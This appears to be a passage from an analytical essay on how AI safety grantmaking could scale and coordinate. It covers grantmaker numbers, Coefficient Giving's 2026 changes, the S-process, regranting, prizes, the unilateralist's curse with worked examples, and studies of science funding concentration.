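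Scher thought AI safety was in the bottom right. Creating projects is a reasonable response there, but he hadn't seen evidence that it succeeds often enough to justify more grantmakers. Another commenter listed some projects that funders had started successfully, and thought the field might be in the top right instead. Hazell says many of the best successes he knows of are too sensitive to publish. To judge how often creating projects succeeds, outsiders would also need to see the failures, and nobody has published a list of both.

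### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch tested whether grantmakers are scarce by estimating how many workers each one covers. He extended earlier workforce estimates to about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and took Hazell's count to mean about 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. A typical organisation has perhaps ten people, so each grantmaker would cover about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. He thought renewals for groups like MATS and Redwood should take little more than reading their plans and signing off.

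A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio should instead count everyone who could be working on AI safety if funded, since much of the job is bringing in new people. Some grant renewals are quick, but in others the grantmaker helps with hiring, strategy and bigger plans.

Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He wrote that if there were one grantmaker per worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should go and do the work. And if staff have more trouble finding good projects than finding money, the field may have plenty of money, in which case those staff could help more by running projects. Another commenter thought 28 looked low compared with space technology, where funders must assess 75-page technical applications, and asked how much AI safety funders use part-time outside reviewers, the usual remedy in other fields.

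The 2026 forecasts support Abramovitch's suspicion. Using his estimate of 1,400 workers, $1.85 billion comes to $1.3 million each, and still about $660,000 each if the true number is twice as high. Some of this money buys compute or covers several years, and some pays for work outside safety. Even so, people to fund look scarcer than money. More grantmakers would help if they draw in people who would otherwise work on something else, as Coefficient Giving's staff say they do.

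### Fifteen hundred applicants

Muehlhauser wrote in May that Coefficient Giving had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. In June a rejected applicant posted the rejection email. According to the email, there were more than 1,500 applications, and stronger candidates already knew the field, proposed important and neglected projects, and reasoned well about uncertain outcomes.

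Many people want to be grantmakers, but Coefficient Giving believes that few of them can do the job. When one commenter asked why it didn't offer unfilled posts to the runner-up, Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but wouldn't hire anyone below its bar, partly because managers' time is scarce too. The commenter replied that it should then hire more managers. Another commenter doubted that saving managers' time justified leaving millions of dollars unspent.

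The critics have a point. If each unfilled post really holds up $30 million for a year, someone who is right somewhat less often than the current staff would still be worth hiring, unless their mistakes did active harm. Hazell has said that Coefficient Giving probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly. He also pointed out that a manager can check a researcher's draft before publication more easily than they can check a grantmaker's judgement, so funders have reason to be cautious about whom they trust.

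Peter Slattery suggested letting many people start by making very small grants or working part-time, then giving bigger budgets to those whose grants turned out well. A funder would then choose its grantmakers by their record instead of by interview. The shortage is partly a shortage of people with such a record, and a field with one large employer has few places to build one.

### What Coefficient Giving changed in 2026

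Coefficient Giving has also tried to get more from its existing staff. In the spring of 2026, two of its managers led a project to speed up its grantmaking. Coefficient Giving shortened investigations, required fewer sign-offs and cut other steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the bar. It approved $10 million in 12 days for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

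Its managers wanted to move quickly because they think transformative AI could arrive within a few years and because they expect a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so funding them now should make them better able to use the later money.

Staff also encouraged the strongest grantees to ask for more, including bigger compute budgets and higher salaries. This may have increased capacity more than the shorter investigations did. Ten grants at Open Philanthropy's old median of $257,000 total $2.6 million, while ten grants of $10 million total $100 million and don't take forty times as long. Two grantmakers recommended Redwood's latest grant and two recommended Epoch AI's, so those two grants come to about $35 million per person. A new hire can easily reach Muehlhauser's estimate if the grants are big enough.

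Coefficient Giving still says staff time is its main constraint. Through its newest programme, Project Tailwind, it is looking for people who could found ambitious safety projects, especially among staff at leading AI companies.

### Whether it can more than double in a year

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars doubted that any large grantmaker could more than double its giving in a year, though he called this an "incredibly rough rule of thumb". By his figures, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave about $1.4 billion in 2025, so he put their combined ceiling at $2.8 billion.

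Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, up more than 50% according to its chief executive. The $2 billion it was on track to give in 2026 would just about fit the rule, but its giving has probably more than doubled. Berger told Smith in late August that it had already spent more than twice as much as last year. The expected $1 billion for AI safety and $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations also add up to $2 billion before any money for biosecurity or farm animals.

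Much of that growth relies on GiveWell's staff, who choose the grants. In July Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). GiveWell's staff face a similar test, since GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts an increase from $418 million in 2025 to about $1 billion, or 2.4 times as much.

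AI safety is a clearer test because Coefficient Giving's own staff pick the grants. Their AI safety commitments more than doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. Lewars's rule has therefore failed in AI safety, though it is easier to make large multi-year commitments in one year than to keep giving at that level every year.

His wider worry is still reasonable. At one doubling a year, Coefficient Giving would need more than four years to get from $2 billion to the $37 billion a year that Ransohoff forecasts for all causes. For AI safety alone, at that rate, it would need less than two years to get from what it expects to give this year to the middle forecast of $3.7 billion in new money.

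### Whether speed costs care

A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its standard of investigation instead of hiring. Hazell says grantmakers across the field have been lowering theirs.

A rough calculation shows when extra checking is worthwhile. Suppose a grantmaker moves $30 million a year, and money loses a fifth of its value if it arrives a year late. Each extra week spent checking one grant delays about $580,000 in other grants by a year, which costs about $115,000. For a median grant of $257,000, the week is worthwhile only if it has a 45% chance of stopping a grant that would have achieved nothing. For a $160 million grant, a chance of about half a percent is enough, even counting the cost of delaying the grant itself. The one-fifth loss is a guess, but if it were halved or doubled, extra checking would still be much easier to justify for the larger grant.

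Shorter investigations therefore make sense for small grants but are hard to justify for very large ones. An extra week investigating Tsimerman's $10 million grant would have been worth the cost if it had a 1.5% chance of catching a mistake. Nobody doubts his mathematical ability, but running an institute takes other skills. It is harder to judge from outside whether Resolution's six-week investigation was long enough, because the field already knew its founders' work well.

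Standards for what to fund have changed, as have standards for checking. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that both organisations have lowered their funding thresholds. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving aims to do at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. AI safety grantmakers rarely calculate such a number and rely more on experience, conversations and similar past grants, so it would be hard to see whether they had lowered their standards.

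Coefficient Giving's staff still have their existing knowledge when they work faster, and that knowledge is a large part of the case for a lead funder. But on small new projects, they now do less of the extra checking that set them apart from good part-time evaluators. A system built on part-time evaluators might do about as well on such grants.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund built such a system, called the S-process (short for "simulation process"). Each evaluator, or recommender, starts by drawing a curve for every application, showing how valuable each additional dollar to that project would be (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The curve usually falls, because the first $100,000 may pay for something essential and the fifth $100,000 may not. The recommenders discuss their views and revise their curves. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing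 how much he values sending another dollar through each one. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to send money where their curves show the highest value. At the end, the donor can adjust the grants.

Suppose Ann and Ben take turns directing $100,000 until each has directed $200,000, without having to agree on a ranking. Ann wants everything to go to a research group. Ben wants to fund a training course up to $100,000, then the research group up to $300,000. Ann's first turn goes to the group, Ben's to the course and Ann's second to the group. Ben thinks the course can't use any more, so his last turn goes to the group, which ends up with $300,000.

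In 2025 twelve recommenders directed $34.3 million this way, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The three on the freedom track recommended $14.0 million, although the fund had expected that track to direct $2 million to $4 million. Those three recommended $1.56 million of the $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, most of it on condition that others matched it. The six recommenders on the main track recommended only $46,000 for the institute, which would probably have received very little under a majority vote.

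On paper, the method saves experts' time. Twelve people each working the 30 hours the fund asks for would move about $95,000 per hour of their time. Even if they worked three times as long, they would move $32,000 an hour, compared with $15,000 for a Coefficient Giving grantmaker who moves $30 million in a 2,000-hour year. But these recommenders mostly choose among projects that already exist, and the comparison leaves out the time of the fund's staff and of the people who make its quick early grants.

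Recommenders say the 30 hours aren't realistic. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round complained that the fund had allowed an hour for scoring 150 to 200 applications, about 20 seconds each, and that the software was full of bugs. This recommender thought they had read no application in full. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the colleague corrected them when challenged. Nobody follows an applicant from year to year, and decisions come five months after the deadline.

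The fund's staff replied that recommenders had to form views on only 50 proposals, and that the fund had approved more than $8 million in quick grants in two months. The critic still judged the final decisions "moderately good" and thought they probably achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), by someone who has served four times, accepts the specific criticisms but is more positive overall.

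Lightcone Commons uses the same basic method but requires less work. In his announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka writes that evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and he promises a round every three months. Donors can rank projects themselves, rank evaluators to follow, or do both. If two donors with equal budgets want to give a project up to $100,000 and $150,000 respectively, they split the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. No donor or evaluator can block another's grant.

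Habryka suggests that donors who don't know the evaluators should spend about ten hours deciding whom to trust, and that donors who pick projects directly should spend about 50. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which makes it easier to recruit good people who have other jobs but also rewards whoever is best at persuading donors.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts the S-process with giving money to a foundation and deferring to it on the details. A foundation can negotiate in private, steer a grantee over several years or recruit someone to found a new organisation. Competing recommenders can do little of this. The S-process therefore suits applications that Coefficient Giving is too busy to read, but it is a poor replacement for the work Muehlhauser wants new staff to do.

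### Regranting

Manifund reduces the need for central judgement by regranting, as the FTX Future Fund did with larger budgets. A regrantor finds a project, often through personal contacts, and commits money to it with a public explanation. Manifund then checks that it can legally make the grant and pays. Nobody has to persuade a committee, and the money can arrive within days.

Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 with about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. At that size, the time lost to a full professional investigation could be worth more than the grant, so a knowledgeable acquaintance may be the best judge available. But regrantors mostly fund people they know, so a regranting programme widens the field's contacts only if whoever picks the regrantors looks outside the existing network.

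*Lightcone Commons* combines regranting with the S-process. Donors can give people they choose a budget for immediate grants. If a recipient gives a project $10,000 and evaluators later recommend it in the quarterly round, the $10,000 goes back into that recipient's budget. People who spot good projects early can therefore keep making grants, while those who choose badly run out of money unless a donor tops them up. Habryka has in effect built the ladder that Slattery wanted, using later evaluations to test grantmakers.

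### Paying for results

A funder can also promise money for an outcome and let anyone try to achieve it. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed craft into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams together spent over $100 million before one won in 2004, and the funder never had to decide which team was most promising.

An advance market commitment works similarly for products that people will need in large numbers. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, if the vaccines met specified standards. Ransohoff, who made the forecast of AI wealth, launched a comparable $925 million scheme for removing carbon from the air.

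A prize needs experts to write the rules and check the result, but that work doesn't grow much with the size of the prize. Prizes would therefore suit a field with more money than grantmakers. Tallinn's prize for the first AI companies to set up mutual inspections is an early example. A proof of a theorem, or a working tool that meets a published specification, would also be fairly easy to check.

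Much of AI safety is harder to specify. If a funder paid for models that pass an honesty test, a company could train a model to pass it without making the model honest elsewhere. Entrants also have to cover their own costs until they win. A rich company can do that, but a researcher living on grants can't, nor can a small nonprofit like those that now depend on Coefficient Giving.

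## What more funders do to coordination and to harmful grants

Regranting, prizes and part-time evaluators let more people decide which projects get money. A project that the lead funder turns down then has more chances of being funded, whether it is good or harmful. Funders also have to find out what the others are paying for.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which the most optimistic of the people able to act decides for everybody. Its example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a rich landowner, imported a dozen or two, expecting little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

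In their model, each person estimates the value of the step with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. If each person has a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of *N* people makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

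This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. Individual estimates are too high as often as they are too low. As the group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, but its highest estimate gets further from it, and the person with the highest estimate is the one who acts. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winning bidder has often paid too much.

The curse also works in reverse when everybody has to agree, because the most pessimistic person then decides. For example, one permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that the others think would do good.

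### One, three or ten funders

Suppose 100 projects apply for grants, of which 90 would do good and 10 would do harm. Each funder reviews every project independently, with a 5% chance of backing each harmful one and a 40% chance of rejecting each good one. These rates are invented, but it seems reasonable that funders would reject good projects more often than they back harmful ones.

| Who has to approve a project | Harmful projects funded | Good projects funded |
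|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 5% | 60% |
| Any one of three funders | 14% | 94% |
| Any one of ten funders | 40% | 99.99% |
| Two of three funders | 0.7% | 65% |
| Two of ten funders | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| Three of ten funders | 1.2% | 98.8% |

With a single funder, 40% of the good projects go without money. With three funders who can each act alone, that falls to 6%, and with ten it falls to 0.01%.

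If a good project produces 1 unit of benefit and a harmful one does *c* units of harm, the single funder produces an average net benefit of 54 − 0.5*c*. Three funders who can each act alone produce 84.2 − 1.4*c*, and ten produce 90 − 4*c*. Three therefore do better than one unless *c* is more than about 33, and ten do better than three only if *c* is less than about 2. If *c* is more than 108, even the single funder does more harm than good and should stop making grants.

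Most of the benefit comes from the first few funders. The second adds 21.6 good projects, the third adds 8.6 and the fourth adds 3.5. Each also adds nearly 0.5 harmful projects. This fits Lewars's view that the curse is an argument against having many funders, but not against having a few.

The figure of 33 depends a lot on the invented rates. If 30 of the 100 projects were harmful instead of 10, it would be about 8. If each funder backed 20% of harmful projects instead of 5%, it would be about 10. Still, a grant that only wastes money does no more harm than a good grant does good. A project would have to do something like publish a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, or help start a company that speeds up the race between AI developers, to do 33 times as much damage. Few applications carry that kind of risk, so for ordinary grants three independent funders look better than one.

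All this assumes that money is plentiful. On average, the single funder pays for about 55 projects and the three pay for about 86. If there were only enough money for 55, and the three funders paid for whichever approved projects reached them first, they would support 53.6 good projects and 0.9 harmful ones. The single funder supports 54 good projects and 0.5 harmful ones, which is slightly better on both counts.

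AI safety seems closer to having plenty of money. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving was advising dozens of other funders, some with billions to give, in addition to spending Good Ventures' money. But funding is still limited, since some useful projects fall below Coefficient Giving's funding bar.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias the unilateralist's curse creates.

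One way is for each funder to set a higher bar. A funder's decision to back a project matters only if nobody else would have backed it, so the funder should ask what the project is worth assuming everyone else has turned it down. In their model, when projects' true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead with any project they estimate is worth more than zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if four can, at least 1.

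The example with 100 projects shows why the number of refusals matters. If two funders have turned a project down and a third likes it, the project still has a 95% chance of being good. If nine have turned it down and a tenth likes it, the chance is only 4%, so the tenth should not fund it, however convincing it looks.

Funders can also let somebody else decide. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought", because people can keep their own opinions as long as they don't act on them. One rule the paper considers is that only the tallest person may act. This rule gives the decision to one party, although Lewars has written that none of the paper's remedies does, and it removes most of the loss in the paper's simulations. A more sensible version lets the most experienced funder decide, but nothing protects the group from that funder's mistakes.

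A majority vote does better in their simulations and in the example. Requiring approval from two of three funders makes both kinds of error rarer than with a single funder. Requiring three of ten is better still, since it funds only 1.2% of harmful projects and nearly all the good ones. But ten funders would have to make 1,000 assessments instead of 100, and skilled grantmakers are already scarce. Funders could limit the extra work by asking for other opinions only on projects that might do serious damage.

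In the 2022 discussion of centralised grantmaking, one commenter suggested that a central team screen out clearly bad projects and let funders choose freely among the rest. Suppose the team caught half of the harmful projects and wrongly blocked 5% of the good ones. If any of three funders could then fund the remaining projects, about 7% of harmful projects and 89% of good ones would get money. The team wouldn't need to be good at identifying the best projects, which is the harder part of a grantmaker's job.

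### When funders make the same mistakes

Many new donors share employers, friends and advisers, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes. Suppose all the funders reach the same verdict on half of the projects, perhaps because they follow one adviser, and judge the other half independently. Ten such funders, each free to act alone, would back 23% of the harmful projects and 80% of the good ones. Three fully independent funders would do better, backing 14% of the harmful projects and 94% of the good ones.

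The two-of-three vote loses half its advantage over a single funder. It would now pass 2.9% of harmful projects and 62% of good ones, compared with 5% and 60% for a single funder. If the funders always agreed, the vote would have the same results as a single funder.

The effect of adding funders also depends on which mistakes they share. If they all dismiss the same unfamiliar ideas but each favors a different harmful project, together they would fund 14% of harmful projects and only 60% of good ones. That is nearly three times as much harm as with one funder, and just as many missed opportunities. A new donor with a different view of what is worth doing is therefore more useful than one who only gives projects another chance of approval.

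### Which grants the curse threatens

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own principle of conformity. Much of what people now call progress began with someone who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of America's war in Vietnam, although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Under the principle, he would probably have kept quiet. The critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession.

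Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget those who failed. They add that past scholars were often too deferential for other reasons, so encouraging them to act alone could have helped them even if it would not help everywhere. Neither answer shows how deferential AI safety funders are now. The Tactical Opportunities Fund supported technical research early, when the lead funder was slow to expand its own support, which suggests that the field has also gained from funders who acted independently.

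Other safeguards often catch a mistake before it does much harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that a computer model flags for possible side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on anyway, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse is most dangerous where society has no such protection, which includes rare catastrophes, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and future AI falls into all three categories.

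Most AI safety grants have later checks that keep them out of the dangerous category. A funder that pays for a year of mathematics can read the results and decline to renew. But nobody can take back a published method for getting round a model's safeguards, or easily undo a campaign that has turned politicians against a policy. Funders have most reason to consult one another before they pay for something that is hard or impossible to reverse.

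### Telling other funders why

A refusal from Coefficient Giving means little unless the reason is known, because its reasons for leaving a good group short of money vary widely, as Muehlhauser explained in his answer to Scott Alexander. Sometimes the group may not even be short of money, because Coefficient Giving has just approved a large grant and the news hasn't spread.

If Coefficient Giving told the Survival and Flourishing Fund its reasons for not funding a group, as Larks suggested, the fund could pay quickly when the group is stuck in a queue, use its own judgement when the group falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, and investigate further when Coefficient Giving has negative private information. In the example, a project that one funder likes after two others have evaluated and refused it has a 5% chance of being harmful. The chance is about 1% if the other two refused only because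 they had no time to read the application.

Grantees tell funders things in confidence, and might be less frank if they expected funders to share them with each other. One funder's low opinion could also count against an applicant with every other funder. Sharing a category instead of a full assessment would limit both problems, but a category like "we know something worrying" would hurt an applicant who had no chance to respond. A commenter in the 2022 discussion wanted funders to tell applicants when they thought a project might do harm, and to offer a conversation with an expert on its risks. Otherwise the applicant may look for another backer.

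In 2026, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds asked trusted organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute, according to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*. Each organisation could rate a grant positive or negative, or abstain. The company used the answers in deciding which grants to put forward, but wasn't bound by them. This is close to the targeted second opinion that the example supports.

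The panel's members were organisations that the company had recommended for funding or worked with before, so they might have been judging competitors or might have shared the company's blind spots. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that nine took part and only four are named, and that the company had to correct earlier messages that made the panel sound as if it could approve or veto grants. Consultation works better when people know in advance how their opinions will be used. The company's chief executive admitted that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

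### Paying twice, or not at all

In the example, three funders who each approve 60% of the 90 good projects approve 162 grants between them, but these go to only 84 projects. If every funder paid in full without talking to the others, 78 of the grants, almost half, would go to projects that were already fully funded. A second grant isn't always wasted, since a group can use it to grow or keep it as a reserve, but the money would usually do more good at an unfunded project.

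Lightcone Commons avoids much of this by splitting a project's cost among the donors who want it and refunding early grants, but most funders have no such system. Brooks (2026) complains in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter.

Two funders can also leave a project unfunded because each hopes the other will pay. Suppose a project needs $1 million. Each funder values the project at 3, its own next-best use of a million dollars at 2, and the other funder's next-best use at 1. The table shows one funder's payoff in each case.

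| | The other pays | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| This funder pays | 3 | 4 |
| This funder waits | 5 | 3 |

If both funders pay, the second million is wasted, so each gets only the 3 from the project. Each would rather pay than see the project fail, but would most like the other to pay. A funder does better by waiting if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of paying. If each pays with exactly that probability, neither gains by changing its choice, and the project gets nothing 44% of the time and two grants 11% of the time.

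The two funders could avoid this with a phone call if they can agree on who pays. Agreeing is easier when they value each other's projects, and if each values the other's next-best use of the money as highly as its own, neither minds who pays. A matching offer also helps by giving funders a reason not to wait. For example, up to $5 million of Jaan Tallinn's offer for his inspection prize depends on other funders adding money.

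Splitting a big grant creates the opposite danger, that a good project goes unfunded. If a good project needs money from all three funders in the example, it gets it only 22% of the time, because any of them can block it. A single funder able to pay the whole sum would back it 60% of the time. For grants the size of Resolution's, several smaller funders are a poor replacement for one large one unless they agree to rely on a shared assessment.

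### One application, several judges

Brooks describes applicants filling in slightly different forms for five funders, and each funder doing the same research on the field from scratch. He proposes a public database of organisations and projects, with reviews from experienced people. Grantees would keep one profile up to date and send funders a link.

The project also ran a $1 million grant round to test the idea. It received 581 applications and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. Brooks had hoped to give out about $1 million a month if the round went well, but by November his team had not announced a second one.

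Funders can share an application form and still make separate decisions. Britain's Alignment Project takes one application and lets each of its partners score it. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, so when the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its waiting applicants went straight into another round. Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and two other funders ran a joint call, worth up to $10 million, for research on the safety of systems with many AI agents.

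Shared reviews are riskier than shared forms. When a commenter asked Brooks about the downsides of his database, he listed low-quality reviews that help harmful projects, public criticism that hurts people, and applicants trying to please the crowd. He thought all of these were manageable. Shared reviews can also make funders less independent, since ten donors who follow the same top-rated list are in effect one donor. Funders could reduce this risk by freely sharing facts, such as who has been paid and how much money a group has left, but writing down their own verdicts before reading anyone else's.

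### A strategy nobody owns

Funders who avoid duplicating each other's grants can still leave large gaps, because each may sensibly choose the best application it receives while nobody looks for important projects that haven't applied. Coefficient Giving helps identify missing projects for the whole field by publishing a list of organisations it wants founders to start. Any other funder can fund organisations on the list.

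Funders can also divide the work. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its grant program for people changing careers over to BlueDot Impact, along with money to run it. BlueDot decides on smaller grants within days, so applicants probably benefit. But anyone it turns down can no longer apply to Coefficient Giving's program instead.

Without such arrangements, many separate funders may end up choosing the same things. Madsen and Aagaard (2020), in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, found that a small elite of researchers and a very select group of topics received much of the money, even though Denmark had several public and private funders. They think the likely causes include funders' overlapping priorities, similar ideas of excellence and a lack of coordination.

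### What studies of science funding find

Most research on concentrated science funding asks whether to give a few scientists large grants or many scientists small ones. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on this question. Nineteen of them compared grant size with results, usually measured in papers or citations. In 17 of these, larger grants brought no extra benefit, worse results, or gains that shrank or stopped beyond some size. The other two found larger grants did better, but didn't check whether the benefit eventually levelled off.

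The funding level at which returns start to diminish varies a lot. In one study of American medical research, a laboratory's output rose only modestly once its funding passed about $250,000 to $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. In another study, on mental health research, returns began to diminish at about $4.5 million. Aagaard and colleagues conclude that grants can be too small as well as too large, but that most countries and fields have probably concentrated funding too much.

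Fortin and Currie's *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013) helps explain why. They studied 374 Canadian scientists and found that two small grants produced 20% more high-impact articles than one large grant. A scientist with twice the average funding could expect a better top article than a colleague with average funding, but results varied so much between people that the better of two scientists with average funding usually beat the one with double. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016), another Canadian study, makes a similar case for funding more people, partly because discoveries depend on luck. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* finds that each scientist started more new topics with a larger grant, but the funder got the most new topics for its money from the smallest grants.

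These results are a good reason to fund many AI safety researchers, but they provide little evidence about how many grantmakers there should be. One grantmaker can spread its money widely (Coefficient Giving's public lists show 232 grants on AI and catastrophic risks for 2025), and fifteen grantmakers can all fund the same organisation, such as Redwood. The studies also mostly cover university scientists, while Resolution's grant has to build a whole organisation and pay for expensive computing. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that some science needs shared equipment, such as telescopes and supercomputers, that small grants can't buy.

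Citation counts also don't measure harm, which is what AI safety funders worry about most. A paper that made it easier to build a dangerous virus would count as a success if it were widely cited. The studies can therefore show that spreading money leads to more good work, but not whether it also pays for more harmful work.

A few studies look at the number or variety of funders, and their findings conflict. Perruchas, Arias-Diaz-Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the connection between funding configurations and research teams' interdisciplinary practices*, followed research teams in Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands from 2009 to 2019. Teams with more funders, and more varied ones, did more work that combined fields. Perruchas and colleagues suggest that teams answering to several funders' priorities have more reason to work this way. But *Knowledge-integrated research is more disruptive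 when supported by homogeneous funding sources*, a study of American biomedical research published between 1975 and 2005, found that work combining fields did more to change the direction of science when all its funders belonged to the same government department. Of two studies in the review, one linked a wider variety of funders to more citations, and the other found that the number of funders predicted citations only weakly.

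None of these four studies shows whether extra funders cause better work, because strong teams attract several funders more easily and their papers might have done well with only one. The evidence on funder numbers is too thin to decide the argument either way. The Danish result is probably the most useful for AI safety, because new AI safety funders may also have overlapping priorities and similar ideas about who does good work.
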